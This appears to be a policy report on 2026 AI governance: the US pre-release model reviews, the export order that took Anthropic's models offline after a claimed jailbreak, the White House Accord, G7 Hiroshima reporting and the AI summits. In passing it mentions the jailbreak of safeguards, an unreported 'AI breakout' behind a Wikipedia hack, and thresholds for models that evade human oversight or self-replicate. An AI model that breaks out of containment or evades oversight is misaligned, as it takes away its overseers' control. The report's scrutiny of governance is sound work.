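In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, examine new models before release. The reviews cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

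Trump extended the idea on 2 June with an executive order on AI innovation and security. He had postponed signing a similar order less than two weeks earlier because he had doubts about it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The signed version encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) notes that earlier drafts had 90 days.

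The government kept the detailed framework for this access confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy also leaves foreign governments that want to set up matching tests with no public text to work from.

### Eighteen days without two models

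Ten days after signing a voluntary arrangement, the administration issued a compulsory order to Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. The next day a well-known jailbreaker, someone who tricks models into ignoring their safeguards, claimed on X to have defeated Fable's. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5.

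The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, a "deemed export". Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that several accounts called the order the first export control on specific AI models, as opposed to chips and other hardware.

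Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasons for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in making these claims. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

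Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards. The directive, read literally, then shut out those British testers and all other foreigners. As a result, the governments most likely to find a dangerous flaw before an attacker did had no assurance that they could keep testing.

Allies reacted within days. The ban came up at the G7 summit in Evian that week, and more than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that it took the strongest tools away from cybersecurity defenders, as DW reported. Anthropic had given 200 institutions in 15 countries access to an earlier version of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). In Europe, politicians who agree on little else responded with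 calls for AI sovereignty. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) quotes Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders.

The Commerce Department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of American organisations. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company did not meet its commitments. OpenAI had meanwhile limited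 its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's new official name for all AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Reports in December name SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. The companies accepted several layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards.

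The accord is voluntary. At the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, critically summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

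On 3 December the president's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. By 31 December the six companies are to hire outside safety auditors and, as Reuters reported, form internal safety teams. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

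The 2023 commitments had no deadlines, and these dates fix that weakness. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether Meta has an auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because none of the four deadlines is for publishing findings. A foreign regulator whose citizens use these models will learn about their safety only if a company or the White House shares the results.

### An unreliable partner?

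Many people abroad concluded from the June episode that the United States was no longer a safe supplier. Kim (2026), in *Mythos Export Controls?*, describes allies realising that Washington could cut off access whenever it chose. According to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, the security executive Alex Stamos said American companies were also rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models. The United States broke no promise in June, since it had never guaranteed foreigners access to a model. But it had spent a year urging them to build on American AI without mentioning the risk of losing access, which the ban made clear.

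Supporters of the administration's approach can answer that speed and leverage matter more than predictability. The Commerce Department acted two days after the public jailbreak claim, while a treaty or statute takes years. If the flaw had been as serious as officials feared, a delay could have helped attackers everywhere, including in allied countries. Lutnick also got specific commitments from Anthropic, backed by a threat he had just shown he would carry out, whereas nobody could enforce the 2023 commitments that way.

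The gain from this leverage was smaller than it looks. Anthropic was one of only two companies for which there was public evidence of information sharing with the government in 2024, and it had let officials test Fable before the launch. The ban therefore fell on one of the more cooperative developers, and other companies may conclude that early cooperation offers little protection.

The allies' conduct gives the administration a better argument. On 25 June, while the ban was still in force, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Britain, Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. Governments that had given up on Washington would have stayed away. But both declarations are non-binding and easy to sign, and a government can join an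 American coalition on chips while funding a domestic alternative to American models. Because new data centres and models take years to build, five months of signatures are weak evidence of how much trust the United States has lost.

American leverage is more effective in supply chains than in safety work. A country that needs American chips will tolerate a good deal of unpredictability to get them. Joint safety work depends more on goodwill, because the British institute decides whether to share a flaw it has found, and a foreign ministry decides whether to write American testing methods into its own rules. Both will hesitate if the next executive order could end the arrangement.

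### What Congress could make permanent

The Congress that sits from January 2027 could put several of these arrangements into law, so that a new president could not revoke them on the first day. The government's testing centre has the broadest support. Before a hearing in January 2026, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many of the 89 recommendations in a bipartisan House report matched Trump's Action Plan, including one to advance AI evaluations. In February, senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). A 2024 bill of the same name would have given the AI Safety Institute a statutory basis and directed officials to form a coalition with allies on AI standards. The 2026 bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

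Congress could also legally require early access and outside audits, with published criteria and a summary of results that foreign regulators could read. To change export controls, it would have to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act exempts these decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review, which is why a letter on a Friday evening was enough to take two models offline. Congress could require the Commerce Department to give written reasons, hear the company within days, and exempt allied governments' testers.

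A new statute might also move American law away from the OECD's definition of AI. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, defines AI partly as a system that performs tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". That wording comes from a 2018 defence act, which predates the OECD's definition. If Congress enacted the draft, companies would have one more definition to reconcile with those in Europe.

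Any of these bills needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Even then, the executive branch has to carry out the law. Congress established USAID as an independent agency by statute in 1998, but the Trump administration still closed it in 2025.

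## The G7 Hiroshima Process and its code of conduct

On 30 October 2023, the day Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, along with a code of conduct that spells out each principle as an action. Both texts are voluntary. They came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started five months earlier as that year's G7 president. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU takes part in its meetings.

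### From mandate to code in five months

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts only two commitments on AI by G7 leaders between 2019 and 2022. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, and to hold its discussions by the end of the year. On 7 September the digital ministers promised to write guiding principles for developers. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes one they were already considering, that developers should publicly report their models' capabilities and limitations. Less than eight weeks later the leaders welcomed the finished texts in a joint statement (G7, 2023).

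The G7 could move this fast partly because much of the code's wording already existed. Inflection, one of the seven companies that made commitments to the White House in July, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code builds on those commitments and extends them beyond the United States. The two texts support this, since both mention models that could copy themselves, "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for people who find flaws, and programmes to detect insider threats.

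This common origin is also the most likely reason for the shared date, which VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted at the time. Biden's officials were working on the order and the code at the same time. Publishing both on the Monday, two days before the British AI Safety Summit was due to open, let the White House arrive there with a domestic policy and one agreed with allies.

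In December the digital ministers added principles for everyone who builds or uses AI and endorsed the full package as a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* calls it the first of its kind that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

### Eleven actions, and which of them an outsider could check

The table covers all the actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The right-hand column is a judgement based on the wording of each action and on what companies usually publish.

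| What developers should do | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, with internal and external testing | Partly. External testers can confirm that they took part, but only the company knows what it left untested |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Partly. A reward scheme for reporting flaws is public, but most fixes are not |
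| 3. Publish reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Yes. Each significant release either has a report or lacks one |
| 4. Share information about risks and report incidents | Mostly no. Outsiders seldom learn of an incident that a company keeps quiet |
| 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk | Yes for disclosing a policy, mostly no for following it |
| 6. Invest in security, including the protection of model weights | Mostly no. Companies have good reason to keep the details secret |
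| 7. Mark AI-generated content, where technically feasible | Yes, if the company offers a tool for detecting the mark |
| 8. Prioritise research that reduces risks | Partly. Papers are public, but budgets usually are not |
| 9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as climate and health | No. "Prioritise" has no measure |
| 10. Help to develop and use technical standards | Partly. Membership of standards bodies is often public, but internal use of a standard is not |
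| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Mostly no. Few developers publish their training data |

Compliance can be checked only for the actions that consist of publishing something. The code names the gravest risks specifically but is vague about what developers should do about them. Action 1 covers help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city, and developers "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". Under the preamble, developers should not build or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This is close to a prohibition, but the G7 set no threshold for "substantial" and named nobody to apply one.

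The governments themselves promised very little. Outsiders could hold them to only one commitment, to develop proposals for monitoring tools, and they kept it. There was some need for these tools because the code had no signing procedure. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted a few months after the code's publication that companies had not signed on to it as they had to national commitments.

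### Thirty-nine questions

Italy made implementing the code a priority of its 2024 G7 presidency. After a ministerial declaration in Trento that March, G7 members called on the OECD to find ways to monitor its implementation, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and opened it to all eligible organisations in February 2025.

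The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections, each labelled with the actions it covers. One question takes a yes or no, and the rest are open, with no page limit. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least once a year and attest that their answers are accurate. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. They may remove an organisation from the list if it stops reporting or is found to have acted inconsistently with its report.

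The OECD publishes every report on its website. By 30 November 2026 the two rounds looked like this:

| Home country of reporting organisation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in the first round reported again in the second, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a South Korean preparatory school. Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 were among the nine that had not. Meta, Nvidia and xAI, half of the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026, appear in neither round.

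National governments seem to have a good deal of influence over who takes part. Japan, which started the process, supplied more than a third of the first reports. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the presidency and the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in Paris. At the launch in May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version (OECD (2026)), but by the end of November only about 20 of them had a report on the list. Amazon, SoftBank and France's leading model developer, Mistral AI, were among those that had pledged but had no report listed.

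### What readers found in the answers

The OECD's own analysis of the first 20 reports was favourable. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated testing, and the larger technology firms had the most advanced methods for assessing risks to society. Watermarks and similar tools remained rare outside some large firms (OECD, 2025). Several participants said that writing the report had improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. They also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports because it might penalise honesty, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Companies have an interest in opposing rankings, and without some comparison developers gain little by being more careful than their competitors.

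A more critical outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), drew on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people in the AI field and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on a model, so the reports were seldom directly comparable. Most reports did not distinguish current practices from planned ones. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. The review partly attributed these shortcomings to the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not how. It also found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others and referred to documents they had already published, even though they had ample staff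 to answer in detail.

Most answers in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) are a sentence directing the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website that Anthropic can change at any time. A reader in 2028 who wants to know what the company was doing in 2025 will need an archived copy of the site.

Version 2.0 has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, describes it as an improvement but finds that a company could still file a report without naming any risk it faces or explaining how it reduces that risk. The study proposes that companies report against a fixed catalogue of safeguards and say which risk each one addresses.

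### One answer against one action

Action 4 is a good test of the code because states and rival developers most need to hear about failures. Under this action, developers should share information on security risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and report relevant information to public authorities and the public. The OECD asks organisations whether and how they share information about incidents with others, and whether they report incidents publicly.

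OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists four ways the company shares information. OpenAI notifies customers, partners or researchers directly, makes legally required disclosures to regulators, posts publicly about incidents with a broader impact, and joins voluntary schemes such as sharing red-team results. It does so "when appropriate", weighing transparency against security and confidentiality.

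On paper this covers most of Action 4. But OpenAI does not define an incident, set a deadline, name an authority it would inform or say how many incidents it had shared. In spring 2026 an AI breakout that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany went unreported. That September OpenAI said it was reviewing how it reports such events and would soon share a framework, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). Not reporting the breakout was a poor result for Action 4, but it did not clearly contradict the 2025 answer, which let OpenAI decide what was appropriate. The company published its next report in October and remains on the OECD's list.

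OpenAI's answer on testing, which falls under Action 1, is much better. OpenAI reports that more than 100 external red-teamers from 29 countries worked on GPT-4o before launch, and it names METR and Apollo as outside groups that assessed another model, so a journalist could check with them. It is unclear whether the code prompted any of this testing. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the code beside the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul, and a developer that has made similar promises in several places cannot easily show which one led it to act.

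### From Kananaskis to Evian

Trump had revoked Biden's order by the time the first reports appeared, but he did not withdraw American support for the code, and American companies kept reporting. The change was unlikely to disrupt the process, which needs little from officials in Washington because the OECD runs it and companies write the reports.

The Hiroshima Process lost the leaders' attention. Under Canada's presidency in 2025, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" at Kananaskis in June. Kirton counts 47 commitments in it, of which eight recognise any risk. At Canada's previous summit, in 2018, 21 of 24 AI commitments had dealt with risks. Trump was US president and agreed to the text both times, so a change of president cannot be the whole explanation. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* argued that the discussions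 mostly left out governance of the leading models, and described this as part of a wider turn towards innovation, sovereignty and competition. That autumn, Canada's ministers produced a work plan on energy and AI and left the Hiroshima reports to the OECD.

France returned AI to the G7 leaders' agenda at Evian on 17 June 2026, with a working lunch on its "safe, rapid and effective deployment". *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) listed the guests beforehand, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and of smaller developers such as Mistral, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI. Five days before the lunch, the US Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI".

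The leaders promised closer ties on AI and worked on a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The name suggests some assurance of access for allies, which would address Carney's complaint. The scheme had no visible effect on the dispute, since American organisations still regained access to Mythos 5 before any ally did.

### Ninety-two per cent compliance?

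The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members do what their leaders promise. It picks a few commitments from each summit and gives every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It averages the scores and converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0% and +1 becomes 100%.

In 2024 the G7 leaders promised to ensure that AI makes working life more inclusive and job opportunities more equal. For full marks (+1), a member needed at least four "strong actions", such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up retraining schemes. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave +1 to seven of the eight members (the EU counts as one) and 0 to France. The average score is about 0.88, which converts to 94%.

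| Summit | AI commitments | Number scored | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 1 | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 1 | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 1 | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | 1 | 94% |

Kirton averages the first four scores to get 92%, well above the G7's 78% for all subjects, and concludes that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise on AI. Four commitments out of 32 is a small sample for such a broad conclusion, and some of the four were easy to keep. In 2019, for example, the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" of sharing research results, and all of them complied.

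Compliance is lower for digital policy as a whole. Scott reports in *G7 France* that it averaged 74% across 22 commitments, with Britain first at 90%. Japan, which began the Hiroshima Process, scored 71%, and Italy, which commissioned the reporting framework, came last with 51%. The G7 Research Group found 91% compliance overall with the AI, quantum and digital commitments made at Kananaskis, and 84% for the United States.

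The method rewards activity, so a government that funds four programmes gets full marks even if they help no one or were already planned before the summit. A member that takes a single strong action gets 0, which converts to 50%. The scores also measure only government action, and because the Hiroshima code is for companies, even a perfect score would not be evidence that a developer had tested a model properly.

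### Seven governments and everyone else

The G7 wrote its code to promote safe AI "worldwide", but it has no members from Africa, Latin America or the developing countries of Asia. China, the main rival of the United States in AI, is not a member either. Kirton notes that the United Nations and its telecommunications agency claim a better right to lead because they represent all countries, including poorer ones left behind by AI.

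In May 2024 Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to involve countries beyond the G7. It began with 49 countries and regions, mostly OECD members. Bogen and colleagues report that by January 2026 the group had 57 countries and one region, and that 27 international organisations and companies had joined a parallel Partners Community. Friends Group members endorse the aims of the process and encourage their companies to report, but they take on no duty that an outsider could check. China is not a member, and its companies could not have filed a report in the first round, which was open only to organisations from OECD countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI and adherents to the OECD principles.

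Defenders of the G7 can also point out that its seven governments, which largely agreed, produced a code in five months, and that most Western companies developing frontier AI have their headquarters in a G7 country. The code places duties on those developers, not on other countries. Maremonti (2024), in *The G7 and AI Governance*, accepts that the G7 can have a prominent role but argues that it must deepen and broaden its cooperation to keep that role.

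This defence is reasonable for a voluntary code, since a Kenyan ministry loses nothing if OpenAI publishes more about its tests. The defence gets weaker as others build on the text. The Paris Call of autumn 2026 cites the Hiroshima Process, and if regulators start to treat the eleven actions as the standard of care, they will affect companies and users in countries that had no part in the drafting. The Friends Group gave those countries a way to support the code only after the G7 had finished writing it.

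## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Two days after the G7 published its code of conduct, the United Kingdom opened an AI summit at Bletchley Park for a wider group of countries, including China. Governments met again in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. All the texts they adopted are non-binding. The United States and China both endorsed the main texts from Bletchley Park and New Delhi, but China did not endorse the one from Seoul, and the United States did not endorse the one from Paris.

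| Summit | What the host wanted | Endorsers | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Agreement on the risks of frontier AI and on next steps | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | More specific promises, with innovation and inclusivity beside safety | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
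| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", including investment, jobs and energy use | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Wider access to AI, above all for developing countries | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Agreeing on the danger

Rishi Sunak's government called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns in its best-known sentence that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories said this could happen if people misuse a model on purpose, or if developers lose control of one that does not do what they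 intended. China's agreement to this wording was an achievement because it had no part in writing the OECD principles or the G7 code.

The promises were much weaker than the warning. Governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation, build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and develop policies to address them, while recognising that national approaches might differ. Outsiders could check little more than whether the governments met again in 2024, which they did, and whether they supported joint research.

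On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not the Chinese government or any Chinese company. China was not part of the plan to test frontier models, although it had agreed that they could be dangerous.

The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists the same ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the EU. Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video session on innovation and inclusivity, so the agenda had begun to widen before France and India took over as hosts.

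The ministers' statement from Seoul contains the most specific government promise from any of the four summits. The ministers agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, meaning levels of capability at which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards. As an example, the UK government cited a model's ability to help people build biological and chemical weapons, and *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* mentions a model's ability to evade human oversight. Ministers planned to work on proposals before the summit in Paris, but the statement adopted there contained no thresholds.

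### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments had more success with companies, announcing that 16 had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted two of them, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded additional companies in February 2025, bringing the total to 20.

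AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy texts, sets out eight numbered commitments. The core of them is a procedure:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, explains how it chose them and gives examples.
2. It assesses its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training, and monitors how close they are to a threshold.
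3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below the threshold, including security for model weights.
4. If no safeguards can do that, it does not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting out its approach before the Paris summit.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives an untrained person real help in making a dangerous virus. Testers find that a new model does this, and the company adds filters. If the testers can still get the information, the company has to keep working on the safeguards, and if nothing works it has to stop. But the company chose the threshold and decides whether the filters are good enough. Its home government contributes only "as appropriate". The company may also change its approach later if it publishes its reasons, so it could avoid ever having to stop by raising the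 threshold.

The Seoul commitments still improved on the ones companies had made to the White House in 2023, because they had a deadline and required a specific document. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Britain had chosen to lead an international report on AI safety, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

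### Who kept the commitments

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, showed this position in December 2025:

| What the company had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower (2) | IBM, a summary of its existing AI governance; Samsung, a framework for AI that runs on devices |
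| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts IBM and Samsung as failures, bringing the total to eight out of 20. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. The failures also included a French company, Mistral, although France hosted the summit at which the frameworks were due.

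Twelve companies already had a framework by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). So the late companies did not catch up during the rest of the year, and no government penalized them for it.

Publishing a framework is only a first step, because a company can fill it with vague promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Each company received a score on each criterion, 780 scores in all, with quotations and reasons.

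Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall with methods already in use. The gap was widest in governance, where combining the best practices would give 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

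Companies had promised in Seoul to set clear thresholds, but every one scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its framework used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. They had also promised to halt in extreme cases, but most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, others could follow.

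Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. This appears to breach the Seoul text, which lets companies change their approach but requires them to give their reasons publicly.

The researchers graded what the documents commit a company to do, so the 18% figure does not mean that companies kept 18% of their promises. A company may do more or less than it writes down. The researchers also set a high standard, since nuclear and aviation firms have had decades to develop their methods. There is little evidence on whether companies follow their own frameworks. By May 2025, only Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had committed to outside reviews of whether they do.

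The frameworks matter more in 2026 because some now have legal force. California's law on frontier models, in effect since January, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. These duties apply whether or not a company signed anything in Seoul. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation in California, and a vague framework is hard to violate.

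Companies also keep rewriting the documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from February 2026 onwards, numbered 3.0 to 3.4. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but anyone checking whether Anthropic followed its policy for a particular model first has to find out which version applied when that model was released.

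### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

France and its co-host, India, broadened the third summit's subject. Their Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (a different text from the Paris Call on AI of autumn 2026) put wider access to AI first, and also covered work, the environment and international governance. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries as signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, including the Vatican, the EU and the African Union Commission.

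The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, so the best guide to its reasons is the speech the vice president gave at the summit three weeks after taking office. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a very promising technology and unfairly benefit the companies that already lead it. He cited the EU's data protection law as an example of bad rules, saying it burdened small firms with endless compliance costs and led some to block European users. He also objected to European rules on online misinformation as a threat to free expression.

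Vance wanted "international regulatory regimes" that encouraged AI instead of strangling it, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He also told them not to rely on cheap technology from authoritarian states. Emmanuel Macron replied in his closing speech, after Vance had left, that he too favoured cutting red tape but that people would not trust AI without regulation, DW reported.

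Vance's argument about incumbents has some merit, because a large company can spread legal costs over many more customers than a start-up can. The argument is much weaker against the kind of safety rule discussed at the earlier summits, which concerned only frontier developers. It also has little to do with the Paris statement, which imposed no regulations. Vance was mainly attacking European law, and by refusing to sign, the administration avoided endorsing a summit whose host was defending regulation.

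Britain objected for almost the opposite reason, that the text did too little. The government agreed with much of it but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

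Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. The head of AI work at Full Fact, a fact-checking group, warned that Britain was risking its reputation as a leader on safe AI. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it left room to work closely with American partners.

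Britain's later conduct also makes the official reason harder to believe. In New Delhi a year later, it endorsed a declaration with even less on governance and national security, so a concern about national security cannot by itself explain both decisions. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, but this does not prove that Keir Starmer's government was following Washington. It may have decided that the wording of such texts mattered less than it had thought.

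### How the wording changed

India was the first developing country to host the summit series. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), India opened its summit to 300,000 people, whereas the Bletchley Park summit was closed. The resulting declaration, published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven themes, including affordable computing, skills and energy efficiency.

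| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | The main subject. Frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" | One of three goals, with a plan for shared thresholds | One priority among several; AI should be "safe" and "secure and trustworthy" | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI", as one theme of seven |
| **Catastrophic risk** | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks", such as help with biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
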